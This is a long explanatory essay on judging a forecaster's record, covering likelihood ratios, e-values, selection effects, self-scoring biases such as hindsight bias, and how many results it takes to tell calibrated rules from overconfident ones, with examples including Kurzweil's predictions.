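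Some standard priors depend on the sampling plan. Jeffreys's general method for choosing a prior gives one prior for someone who plans to make five predictions and another for someone who plans to keep predicting until the first miss, so anyone who uses it needs to know the stopping rule.

### Betting against 50% coverage

An *e-value* limits the risk of a false success even if nobody chose the stopping point in advance. It is the money someone has after starting with £1 and betting against a hypothesis at odds that are fair if the hypothesis is true.

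The hypothesis is that the friend has 50% coverage. Someone who believes this should be willing to pay out £2 for every £1 staked on a hit, and the same for a miss. Before each outcome, the friend stakes 80% of the money on a hit and 20% on a miss. A hit then multiplies the money by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and a miss multiplies it by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The friend splits the full amount the same way on the next prediction.

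If coverage is 50%, the average multiplier is (1.6 + 0.4)/2 = 1, so the friend can't expect to make money. A large gain is therefore evidence against 50% coverage. Without a miss, five hits turn £1 into £10.49, six into £16.78 and seven into £26.84. With one miss, the friend needs nine hits to pass £20.

The usual threshold is 20, because of a result the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. Suppose the friend plans to stop on reaching £20, and P is the chance of ever reaching it if coverage is 50%. The average final sum is then at least £20 × P. No plan for stopping can raise the average of a fair bet above £1, so P can't exceed 1/20, or 5%, even if the friend checks after every prediction for a lifetime. With these stakes, the actual chance is between 3% and 4%, because the friend usually overshoots £20.

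The multipliers 1.6 and 0.4 come from the second view, and the £10.49 is its likelihood ratio of 10.5. Arnold and colleagues explain that when a hypothesis gives every result a definite probability, an e-value against it can always be written as a likelihood ratio. They trace the idea to the sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Wald's tester had to stop and decide when the ratio crossed a preset boundary, whereas someone using e-values may stop for any reason. A Bayesian and a hit-counter can both accept the friend's figure, although the Bayesian will also want prior odds.

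The friend has to choose the stakes before each outcome. Someone who puts everything on a hit every time has £32 after five hits, which is past the threshold, but a single miss leaves them nothing to stake again. If the friend could name the stakes afterwards, five hits would always be worth £32. Putting 80% of the money on a hit and 20% on a miss makes it grow fastest in the long run if coverage is 80%.

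The protection reduces the test's power. If the friend had promised in advance to stop at five predictions, the ordinary test would have rejected 50% coverage, because five hits in a row would then have a 3.1% chance. The e-value of 10.5 is below the 20 needed to reject it. A friend with true 80% coverage would need about 17 predictions on average to reach 20, and reaching it would be evidence only against 50% coverage, since a forecaster with 70% coverage would eventually reach it too. Henzi and Ziegel found the loss of power acceptable with a lot of data. They compared methods of forecasting rain at four European airports, using ten years of records, and e-values led to largely the same conclusions as ordinary tests.

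### When forecast periods overlap

The friend can stake the winnings from one prediction on the next only if the first has already resolved. Someone who makes a one-year forecast every month will have made twelve forecasts before the first result arrives.

Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, dealt with this for monthly forecasts of inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland, made up to twelve months ahead. For the twelve-month forecasts, they keep twelve separate accounts, one for each calendar month. Winnings from one January's forecast are bet on the next January's, and likewise for the other months. The e-value is the average of the twelve balances, not their product.

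If the friend's five predictions were one-year forecasts made in successive months, each would have its own account. Five hits would leave £1.60 in each account, so the e-value would be 1.6 instead of 10.5.

Ville's result applies to each account but not directly to the average, so someone who wants to stop at any time needs a stricter rule. Grob and colleagues average each account's highest balance so far and multiply the threshold by 2.718 times the natural log of the number of accounts. With twelve accounts, a threshold of 20 becomes about 135. They found that this rule often had too little power to detect problems at long horizons.

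One-month forecasts don't overlap, so the e-value, which is the money made by betting against a model's calibration, can be tracked as it rises and falls. One model of US inflation gave forecasts that were too wide in the 1990s and too narrow in the early 2000s. The e-value reached the order of 10,000 in the 1990s and then declined. It declined because the bets were still on the forecasts being too wide after they had become too narrow, not because the model had improved. An ordinary test on the whole period found nothing wrong, with a p-value of 0.97, because the two faults had cancelled out.

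### Hits that arrive before misses

A prediction that something will happen by 2030 can come true in 2027, but it can't fail until the end of 2030. Anyone who counts before the deadline will therefore find too many hits among the resolved predictions, with a bias towards things that happened fast.

Suppose a forecaster makes ten predictions of this kind, each with a ten-year deadline and a stated level of 80%. Five of the events happen, in years 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9, and the other five don't happen by the deadline. The last column of the table shows how many hits a calibrated forecaster could expect by each date if each event had the same chance of happening in every year it was still pending.

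| End of year | Hits | Misses | Still open | Record so far | Hits expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 out of 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 3 out of 3 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 out of 4 | 5.5 |
| 9 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 out of 5 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 out of 10 | 8.0 |

The record is perfect for nine years and mediocre in the tenth. Nobody has hidden a miss or bent a ruling.

E-values don't protect against this. Their guarantee assumes that the order in which bets settle doesn't depend on who wins. Here the winning bets settle first. With the same stakes as before, the forecaster would have £10.49 at the end of year 9 and 11p a year later. A Bayesian who left the open predictions out of the likelihood ratio would be misled just as badly.

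One remedy is to wait for the deadline and count every prediction that shares it. Another is to compare the hits so far with the number expected by now, as in the last column. By year 9 the forecaster is nearly three hits short, so the open predictions are already evidence of overconfidence. This comparison requires the forecaster to say how the 80% is spread over the ten years. Otherwise, the forecaster can reply that most of the events were due near the end.

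The bias reverses for predictions that something will *not* happen by a deadline, because such predictions can fail early but can succeed only at the deadline. Gott's predictions about Broadway shows had a milder version of this problem, since those for shows still running could fail only if the shows lasted too long. Reviewing a single prediction early requires the same care, as with a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that came up for review ten months early.

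### The best record out of twenty

The listener may have heard about the friend only because of the five hits. Suppose twenty people, all with 50% coverage, each make five predictions. The chance that at least one of them gets five out of five is about 47%, the same as for the friend who tried twenty rules and reported the best. With a hundred people it is 96%. Unlike that friend, every forecaster here can be honest, because people with ordinary records have no reason to mention them.

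An e-value needs a higher threshold in this situation. Each of the twenty forecasters has up to a 5% chance of reaching 20 by luck, so one of them could easily do it. To limit the chance of *any* false success to 5%, the listener should multiply the threshold by the number of forecasters, which raises it to 400. Reaching 400 takes thirteen straight hits instead of seven.

A Bayesian can allow for the group through the prior odds. If two of every twenty forecasters have 80% coverage and the rest have 50%, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and a perfect record again gives a probability of about 54%, however many groups of twenty there are. If the person is well known because of the perfect record, the listener should not also start with more favourable odds on account of that fame, since that counts the record twice.

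### When a bold success is a bad sign

The management researchers Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that some successes can lower a forecaster's standing. They used a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and forecasts by professional economists.

The economists' forecasts came from a *Wall Street Journal* survey. According to FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011), which quotes a *Boston Globe* article on the study, the survey asked about 50 economists every six months to forecast figures such as unemployment and inflation. Denrell and Fang used the surveys from July 2002 to July 2005. They called a forecast extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average forecast, and identified the economists who were best at predicting extreme outcomes. These economists tended to have worse records overall.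 The one with the most correct extreme forecasts, and the highest proportion of them, "had, by far, the worst forecasting record". In *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, a 2013 interview, Denrell said that the forecasters closest to conventional wisdom had been the most accurate.

The economist Sung Won Sohn correctly predicted high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. He credited a visit to a California jeans manufacturer that couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* adds that Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two preceding periods.

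In NYU Stern's summary, *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, the explanation is that extreme outcomes are rare, so people who use all the available information seldom predict them. People who overreact to a few signals predict them often, so they are sometimes right.

Suppose a market crashes in one year out of twenty. Careful forecasters warn of a crash in 10% of the years that have one and in 1% of the others. Excitable forecasters warn of a crash in half of all years, at random. In a crash year, half the excitable forecasters and a tenth of the careful ones are right. If the two groups are the same size, the odds are 5 to 1 that someone who called the crash is excitable. Yet over twenty years with one crash, an excitable forecaster is wrong about ten times and a careful one about once. A careful forecaster's next warning raises the chance of a crash from 5% to 34%, while an excitable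 forecaster's leaves it at 5%.

A writer on the finance blog Daily Speculations attacked the study for using only three years of old data and a measure of success he had never seen before. He reported a correlation of 0.53 between that measure and the average forecast error, and thought a result like this was bound to appear by chance. His complaint about the data is fair, since three years contain only about seven surveys and the same few surprises in the economy affected everyone's score. His complaint about the measure is weaker. Economists who often stray far from the average forecast will tend to have both more extreme successes and larger errors, but that is what Denrell and Fang were trying to show.

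Denrell went further in remarks published by Warwick Business School, saying that successful bold predictions don't signal competence "at all" and that even two in a row are probably a fluke. That doesn't follow for every forecaster. In the crash example, someone who made only two bold predictions in twenty years and got both right is almost certainly careful, because an excitable forecaster would have made about ten. Staying close to the consensus also isn't much use to someone who needs warning of a disaster, since, as FT Alphaville pointed out, the consensus usually misses even ordinary recessions. Like the fourth view, FT Alphaville judged the economist Nouriel Roubini's 2006 warning about the housing market by its argument, which it said was good and would have been worth hearing even if he had been wrong about how bad the recession would be.

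### What the listener should ask

To correct for this, a listener needs to know how many other people were making similar predictions, because each of them was another chance for luck to produce a perfect record. When someone gets a bold prediction right, it is more useful to know how many bold predictions that person has made. The *Boston Globe* article says people fail to ask because of *base-rate neglect*, meaning that they give too much weight to a recent success and too little to the overall rate of failure.

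The friend can say how many predictions they made, provided they haven't dropped any misses. But possibly nobody knows how many people tried the method, because there is no register of people who tried a rule of thumb on five builders' quotes and gave it up. A listener can guess, but the answer depends heavily on the guess. If each person's ranges contain the outcome only half the time, a perfect record on five quotes is unlikely among five people and almost certain among two hundred.

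The listener can avoid guessing by starting a new count on the day they first hear of the friend. Any luck that brought the friend to their attention does not affect later outcomes. The e-value goes back to £1, and the sixth prediction is the first that counts.

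## What goes wrong when forecasters score themselves

Starting a new count with the sixth prediction removes the luck that brought the friend to the listener's attention, but the new count isn't much use if the friend keeps it. Even honest people who score themselves can forget a miss, decide that a miss was really a hit, or misremember what they predicted.

### Forgetting the misses

People tend to seek, remember and read evidence in favour of what they already believe, which psychologists call *confirmation bias*. A friend who believes in a rule may therefore remember its hits better than its misses. Let c be the rule's true coverage, a the chance that the friend remembers a hit, and b the chance that the friend remembers a miss. The apparent hit rate is then

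ca / (ca + (1 − c)b)

Suppose coverage is 50%, and the friend remembers 90% of hits and 40% of misses. Out of 100 predictions, the friend remembers 45 of the 50 hits and 20 of the 50 misses. Hits make up 45 of the 65 remembered predictions, so the rule seems to be right 69% of the time.

The bias depends only on the ratio of the friend's chance of remembering a hit to their chance of remembering a miss. If the friend forgot hits and misses at the same rate, the record would be shorter but not biased. For 50% coverage to look like 80%, the friend would have to be four times as likely to remember a hit as a miss.

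If the friend remembers 90% of hits and 40% of misses, the chance that five remembered predictions are all hits is 16% for a rule with 50% coverage, up from 3% with perfect memory. For a rule with 80% coverage, it is 59%. The likelihood ratio for five out of five is therefore 3.7, compared with 10.5 for a complete record. If the friend never remembers a miss, every rule looks perfect and the ratio is 1.

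Those memory rates are made up, and it is hard to measure how much forecasters actually forget without a full list of their predictions. The formula also works if a and b are the chances that a forecaster *mentions* a hit or a miss. Luu, a software engineer who graded the predictions of well-known futurists, found that those with poor records often used a few successes, or things that sounded vaguely like successes, to promote their next predictions.

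In *Study preregistration*, Wiseman and Watt (2026) compared registered and unregistered studies in parapsychology, which investigates claims of psychic powers. Of the studies that researchers had put on a public register before collecting data, 16% had significant results, compared with 46.6% of unregistered experiments published over the same period. If selective publication explained the whole difference, the formula implies that a significant result was about 4.6 times as likely to be published as any other. Other practices probably contributed, since researchers who don't register a plan can also try several analyses and keep the best one.

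### Explaining a miss away

A forecaster who remembers every miss may still leave some out of the score. LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of Philip Tetlock's 2005 book of the same name, lists seven defences that political experts used when their forecasts failed. Some said they had almost been right, that only the timing was off, or that an unlikely shock had upset a sound forecast. Others blamed bad luck, called the test flawed, said the future was hopelessly unpredictable, or argued that they had made the right mistake given the stakes.

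Any of these can be true, and even a calibrated forecaster sometimes misses through bad luck. But forecasters seldom apply the same reasoning to their hits. If they predicted that the plumber would arrive by noon and he came at 11:58, nobody records the forecast as "almost a miss".

Tetlock also measured how much experts changed their minds. He called experts who relied on one big idea *hedgehogs* and those who drew on many ideas *foxes*. Hedgehogs changed their beliefs 80% as much as Bayes' rule required after a correct forecast, but only 19% as much after a wrong one. Foxes changed theirs about 60% as much as required in both cases.

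Suppose a listener thinks a method's coverage is equally likely to be 80% or 50%. The listener should raise the probability of 80% coverage to 62% after a hit, or lower it to 29% after a miss. A hedgehog would move only to 59% or 46%. A miss should move the estimate almost twice as far as a hit, but it would move the hedgehog's less than half as far.

Tetlock tried giving the experts partial credit for near misses. This helped the hedgehogs more, because they had more misses to excuse, but only implausibly generous credit would have brought them level with the foxes. Experts were also reluctant to allow their rivals the near-miss defence.

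### Ray Kurzweil's predictions

The futurist Ray Kurzweil published predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which he wrote in the 1990s. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 of them and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong.

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 items and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Another group rated them separately. In a follow-up on Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, 34 volunteers rated 105 statements, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reported the results. Luu graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that an article had cited when repeating his claim of 86% accuracy.

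| Judge | Predictions | Share judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86%, counting "essentially correct" |
| Nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42%, counting "weakly true" |
| Second group of volunteers | For 2009 | 30%, counting "weakly true" |
| 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24%, counting "weakly true" |
| Luu | Wikipedia list | 7% |

The first three rows are the fairest comparison because they cover the same book and the same year. Even there, the two groups of outside judges differed by 12 percentage points, though both were much further from Kurzweil's own score.

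Kurzweil's explanations show how he reached such a high score. He ruled that his prediction of personal computers "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" had come true because people carry phones in their shirt pockets and wear iPods on their sleeves. To defend his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be commonly used, he pointed to image sensors, while conceding that the technology was "not yet commonly used in all chips". He also counted some predictions as essentially correct although they were still a few years from coming true. He said he had made them for decades rather than years, but a reader in 1999 could hardly have known that "2009" allowed for this.

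Kurzweil replied that his critics were selective too. One had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones, leaving out nearly all of the 127 that Kurzweil considered correct or essentially correct. This is a good reason to distrust short lists from either side, but Armstrong's volunteers worked through the whole set.

These percentages don't show how good Kurzweil's method was. Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance, because the predictions were so specific, and called Kurzweil an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". But when commenters asked what score chance would give, Armstrong said there was no decent way to work it out. The second view's question, what a sensible rival would have predicted in 1999, remains unanswered.

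### Partial credit and split predictions

A scorer can also change the result by deciding what counts as one prediction. Armstrong's list separated Kurzweil's claim that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, from his remark that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true. That gives one hit out of two, but a scorer who treated both claims as a single prediction would have to record a miss.

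Partial credit can raise a forecaster's score. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, makes predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of the 69 graded so far, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partials and 23 as misses. A partial is a prediction that got the direction right but failed a specific condition, such as the size of an event or the company involved.

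The State of AI Report publishes two scores for its predictions, 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partial hits get half credit. A more generous scorer could count every partial hit as a full one and reach 67%.

How much credit partials get matters more in some years than in others. Of the ten predictions made in 2025, two were hits, five were partials and three were misses. The score for that year is 20% with no credit for partials, 45% with half credit and 70% with full credit. Someone could make the forecasters look good or bad by choosing among these scores, without changing any verdict.

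Even the strict 48% doesn't measure calibration, because the rules require a named event, a threshold and a deadline, but no stated probability. A result of 48% would show excellent calibration if the forecasters thought each event had a 50% chance, but terrible calibration if they thought each had a 90% chance.

### Misremembering the forecast

Even forecasters who rule fairly on what happened will score themselves wrongly if they misremember what they predicted. Once people know an outcome, they tend to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand or how firmly they predicted it, which is called *hindsight bias*.

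*I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974; published in a journal in 1975) tested this on students in Israel. Before President Nixon's visits to Peking and Moscow in 1972, the students gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, or the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing on a joint space programme. Weeks or months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall their probabilities, or reconstruct any they had forgotten. The students then said which events they thought had happened.

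For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after several months. For events they believed had *not* happened, only 57% generally remembered giving lower probabilities than they really had, a share that could easily be due to chance.

The lines that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the typical answers show roughly how large the shift was. A student who had said 50% would remember about 73% if the event seemed to have happened and about 39% if it didn't. Someone who gave five events a 50% chance each, all of which then happened, would therefore remember forecasts that gave this result a 20% chance, when the original forecasts gave it 3%. The forecasts would seem better calibrated than they were, and the forecaster would have less reason to change anything.

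The study covered probabilities for events, not intervals, but the friend could easily make a similar error. If the plumber came at 11:15, the friend might sincerely remember saying "between ten and noon" when they had said "between nine and eleven".

Later research suggests the average effect is real but modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. These results are close, because a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations when the groups are the same size. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.39 means a typical person who knows the outcome gives a higher figure than about 65% of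 those who don't.

Replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists three attempts to repeat another of Fischhoff's experiments, published in 1975, in which people who had been told an outcome tried to answer as if they didn't know it. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The catalogue lists the other two attempts, from 2024 and 2025, as failures, but they may share data, since both also studied depressive symptoms and describe their results in similar words. A Brazilian replication with 431 participants found an effect of only 0.12 when it pooled all its comparisons.

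A second study, by Chen and colleagues and listed in FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, had 608 participants and found an effect of 0.40 on judgements of how likely a result was to be repeated. Participants in these replications, unlike those in the Nixon study, were not asked to recall forecasts they had made, so the results are only indirect evidence about the friend's memory.

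Christensen-Szalanski and Willham thought the main cause was probably how people process information, not a wish to look good. If so, even an honest friend with no reason to boast would be affected.

### How one doubtful ruling changes the odds

Suppose one of the friend's five hits was a prediction that a plumber would arrive within a window ending at noon, and the plumber came at 12:10. The friend counted it as a hit, thinking "noon" obviously meant "about noon". A stricter judge would call it a miss, making the record four out of five.

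That one ruling cuts the likelihood ratio for 80% coverage over 50% from 10.5 to about 2.6. A listener who started with odds of 1 to 9 ends up at a probability of 23% instead of 54%. If the judge also changed a second hit to a miss, the record would count slightly against the friend.

A listener can allow for lenient rulings without knowing which ones are wrong. Suppose the friend counts 30% of misses as hits. A rule with 80% coverage would then appear to have 86%, and one with 50% would appear to have 65%. Five reported hits now give a likelihood ratio of (0.86/0.65)^5, or about 4.1.

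If the friend also remembers 90% of reported hits and 40% of reported misses, the ratio falls to about 2.1. The 30% and the memory rates are invented, but neither habit has to be extreme to remove most of the evidence in a perfect record.

### Can forecasters judge themselves fairly?

Some forecasters are hard on themselves. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. The report ruled this a miss a year later and kept that verdict after chips became central to US export controls. It could have argued that only the timing was off, but it argued instead that a forecast with a one-year deadline should lose credit for being early. The AI 2027 team has also graded its own scenario of rapid AI progress.

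Some forecasters do score themselves harshly, but a listener can't tell from the score alone whether the scorer was harsh or lenient. The listener needs the wording of each prediction and the reasons for each verdict. Once those are public, other people can score the predictions too.

Forecasters can also claim to know best what they meant. One commenter on Armstrong's assessment argued that misunderstandings would lower Kurzweil's score, because a misread prediction is effectively random and most random predictions are false. The commenter added that volunteers might not know about the latest technology. Both points are reasonable, and the second could explain some of the gap in scores for devices that existed in 2009 but few people had seen.

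However, a listener has to act on what the forecaster said. If a forecaster says "the plumber will come by noon" but privately means "will come or at least phone by noon", someone who stays home all morning is still misled. The forecaster's explanation is most useful before the outcome, when it can clarify the wording. If it comes afterwards, judges can score the prediction as worded, score it again after reading the explanation, and publish both scores. The same commenter made a similar suggestion, which was to show the volunteers Kurzweil's arguments and see how far their ratings moved.

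### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Writing a forecast down protects against faulty memory only if someone goes back to read it. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had made no forecasts what they would have said before the trips. These students' answers showed much the same bias as those of students who had written down probabilities beforehand, so making a forecast seems to give little protection by itself.

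Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?*, studied 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences. Rubin reports in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* that those who had registered their plans found their results about as expected as those who hadn't (a correlation of −0.01). Either registration doesn't reduce hindsight bias, or these researchers had little of it to begin with.

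Written criteria have the same weakness. *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, by van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, compared 300 registered plans with the papers that followed and found frequent departures. It also matched 193 of the registered studies with unregistered ones and found that the registered studies were no less likely to report significant results. This conflicts with the large difference that Wiseman and Watt found in parapsychology. Neither team could assign researchers to register or not, so the studies may have differed in other ways. The safest conclusion is that a written rule such as "12:10 is a miss" lets somebody else catch a lenient ruling, but may not stop the friend from making one.

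The evidence that outside judges change the score is stronger. Kurzweil's score for his 2009 predictions fell by at least half when volunteers judged them instead of him. But outsiders make mistakes too, and the 34 people who rated his predictions for 2019 all agreed on only five of the 105, which they judged false. Several judges are therefore better than one, and they should publish how much they disagreed. Some people now use AI models as judges, but the models have to interpret the same vague wording.

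Publishing the whole list prevents selective recall, provided the forecaster made the list before the outcomes were known. It also lets other people correct the other faults. Kurzweil's essay covers all 147 of his predictions and gives his reasons, so anyone can see that he scored the one about computers in clothing as correct by counting computers carried in shirt pockets.

Hiding the forecaster's name has the least direct evidence to support it. Luu and Armstrong's volunteers all knew whose predictions they were judging, so their scores can't show how much Kurzweil's fame helped or hurt him. The argument for hiding it comes from Tetlock, who found that experts remembered their own forecasts as better than they were and other people's as worse. A judge who likes or dislikes the forecaster could easily apply a similar double standard.

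The friend could test for this easily. A neighbour could make five predictions about the same jobs, and someone else could type up all ten in the same style, without names, and give them to a judge. If the judge counts only three of the friend's five hits but leaves the neighbour's score unchanged, the friend has probably been too generous.

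## How much evidence should change trust in a rule

A careful judge can count how many of the friend's five intervals contained the outcome. How much that count should change a listener's trust in the rule also depends on how often people's intervals usually do, which psychologists and economists have been measuring for decades.

### How often personal intervals contain the answer

In the usual experiment, people estimate quantities they can't know exactly and give a range that they are, say, 90% sure contains the answer. One question in Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (1982) was how many eggs are produced in a year. Moore and Healy's *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008) summarizes that study and two later ones as finding that people's 90% intervals contained the correct answer less than half the time.

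Newer experiments give similar or worse results. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* (2024), participants' 90% intervals contained the true value only 30–34% of the time. Participants then made a second estimate, some after a prompt to consider the opposite of their first thought, but coverage stayed at 31–35%.

Soll, Palley and colleagues (2024) suggest one reason for overconfidence in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*. People's distributions were about as concentrated as the real outcomes, but they should have been wider to allow for people's imperfect knowledge of those outcomes. Someone who thinks plumbers' arrival times vary by two hours around eleven o'clock should give a wider window than that, because the average might be noon.

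*Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) found the same problem in stock market forecasts by finance executives, most of them chief financial officers of American companies. Such forecasts may be a fairer test than quiz questions for people who forecast for a living. Every quarter from 2001 to 2011, the executives gave an 80% interval for the coming year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Of more than 13,300 intervals, 36% contained the actual return, and even in the calmest quarters only 59% did.

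These percentages are less precise than they would be with 13,300 independent forecasts, because everyone surveyed in the same quarter forecast the same number, and ten years contain only ten separate one-year returns. The widths of the intervals are better evidence. The average width was 14.5 percentage points, whereas the middle 80% of past one-year returns covered 42.2 points. Only 3.4% of the executives gave an interval that wide.

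The executives learned little from their misses. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, followed those who answered the survey repeatedly. After a miss, they widened their next interval by an average of 2 points, from a starting width of about 12. The increase was 3 points after their first miss and zero by their ninth. They were learning roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, but they had started out so sure the market was calm that a miss hardly changed their view. In the surveys added since the earlier study, 24% of outcomes fell inside the executives' intervals.

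Professional economists are harder to judge because two analyses of the same long-running American survey differ. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) describes a study of 16,559 forecasts in which the economists were 53% confident of being right but were right 23% of the time. *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), on the New York Federal Reserve's blog Liberty Street Economics, found less overconfidence. For forecasts one to two years ahead, the economists' squared errors were two to four times as large as their stated uncertainty implied. If the errors follow a bell curve, their 80% intervals would contain the outcome about 48–64% of the time. For forecasts less than a year ahead, they were, if anything, underconfident. The long-range estimates are rough, and for inflation they don't rule out good calibration.

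### A realistic prior and rival

A listener who knows nothing else about the friend should therefore suspect that the "80%" intervals contain between a third and two-thirds of outcomes. The 50% alternative used so far is near the middle of that range. The choice within the range matters a lot, because five hits are 54 times as likely at 80% coverage as at the finance executives' 36%, but only 3 times as likely as at the better economists' 64%.

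The same research can supply the prior. If only 3.4% of people give wide enough intervals, as in the executives' survey, the prior odds on the friend are about 1 to 28, much lower than the 1 to 9 of the earlier examples. Someone who takes both the prior and the rival from the survey ends up with a 66% probability that the friend has 80% coverage, compared with 54% for the listener who starts at 1 to 9 and uses a 50% rival. The two results are close because, when most people are very overconfident, good forecasters are rarer but also easier to recognise.

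The economists' results suggest starting with more trust when the friend predicts events a few weeks away and less when the events are years away. None of these studies tested rules of thumb about builders, so any prior taken from them is a starting guess.

### How many results it takes

The friend's record reached a ratio of 10.5 after five predictions because it had no misses. A calibrated friend would get all five right only a third of the time, so it helps to know how many predictions an ordinary record needs to reach that ratio.

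As in the second view, let c be the claimed coverage and r the rival's. A hit adds ln(c/r) to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and a miss adds ln((1 − c)/(1 − r)), which is negative if the claimed coverage is higher than the rival's. If the friend's coverage really is c, a share c of the results will be hits, so the average gain per result is

D = c ln(c/r) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − r))

The average reaches a ratio of 10 after

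n = ln(10) / D

results. For 80% against 50%, D is 0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916, or about 0.193. Dividing 2.303, the natural logarithm of 10, by 0.193 gives about 12.

| Claimed and true coverage | Rival's coverage | Results needed, rounded up |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 36% | 6 |
| 80% | 50% | 12 |
| 80% | 60% | 26 |
| 80% | 70% | 90 |
| 80% | 90% | 52 |
| 80% | 95% | 17 |
| 95% | 80% | 25 |
| 95% | 90% | 138 |

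Gross overconfidence shows up quickly, but telling a good rule from a slightly worse one can take as many predictions as a person makes in a lifetime. Rules with high stated confidence are especially slow to test. A 95% rule and a 90% rule differ mainly in how often they miss, and both miss so rarely that most results do little to distinguish them.

On average, a ratio of 100 takes twice as many results as a ratio of 10, and a ratio of 1,000 takes three times as many, because each result adds the same expected amount to the logarithm of the ratio. Individual records vary widely around these averages. After 12 results, a friend with 80% coverage has a 56% chance of a ratio of at least 10 against the 50% rival. After 30 results, the chance is 87%.

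### Telling two forecasters apart

Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* describes a simulation of how many questions it takes to find the better of two forecasters who give probabilities for events, as many do, instead of intervals. One forecaster knew each event's true probability, and the others saw it with varying amounts of random error added. Even with 100 questions, a significance test at the 5% threshold detected a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time. In a tournament of 50 questions, a forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect one 24% of the time, and one with twice as much random error won 8% of the time.

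The formula above also applies here, with the difference between two average logarithmic scores as D. The perfect forecaster scored 0.08 better per question than the noisiest one, so it would take about 29 questions, on average, to reach a ratio of 10 between them.

In one commenter's simpler example, each event has a 45% chance of happening, one forecaster always says 45%, and another always says 55%. The worse forecaster still looks better 24% of the time after 51 events and 8% of the time after 201. By the formula, a ratio of 10 takes about 115 events. Another commenter asked whether anyone should care about a difference that 100 questions can't detect. The post's author replied that being consistently off by ten points does matter. Whether it does depends on the decision. Someone who will act only if the chance is above 50% needs to know which forecaster is right, but with a threshold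 of 20% they would act on either forecast.

Forecasting tournaments use long records for this reason. The Good Judgment Project, a tournament Tetlock helped run, posed more than 100 questions a season and named the top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters". *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), a review of research on forecasting skill, reports that forecasters' ranks in one season correlated at only about 0.4 with their ranks in the next. A hundred questions were enough to identify better-than-average forecasters but not to rank them reliably.

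### When one cause decides several results

All these numbers are valid only if the results are independent. In the first quarter of 2008, Boutros and colleagues had 280 intervals for the stock market's return over the coming year, and every one missed because of the financial crisis. Counting those misses as 280 separate failures would greatly overstate the evidence that one year can provide.

If one cause decided all five of the friend's predictions, the hits count as one, and the ratio against the 50% rival is only 1.6. More often, the listener only suspects a common cause. Let d be the chance that one cause made all five predictions succeed or fail together, and suppose that otherwise they were independent. The probability of five hits is then

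d × c + (1 − d) × c^5

for a friend with coverage c. The likelihood ratio is this figure for 80% coverage divided by the same figure for 50%.

| Chance of a common cause | Likelihood ratio for five hits |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10.5 |
| 10% | 4.8 |
| 20% | 3.4 |
| 50% | 2.1 |
| 100% | 1.6 |

Even a 10% suspicion that the five outcomes share a common cause halves the ratio. Without a common cause, a friend with 50% coverage has a 3% chance of getting all five right. With one, the predictions succeed or fail together, so the chance is 50%. A small chance of a common cause therefore makes the record much more likely for a friend with 50% coverage, while barely changing how likely it is for a friend with 80% coverage.

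The listener can look for a common cause by asking what single event could have made all five predictions fail. If the predictions were about five jobs by the same builder, the builder might have fallen ill. If they were about five different trades in five different years, and nobody can think of such an event, the listener can reasonably assume the predictions are independent.

### The five-for-five record from start to finish

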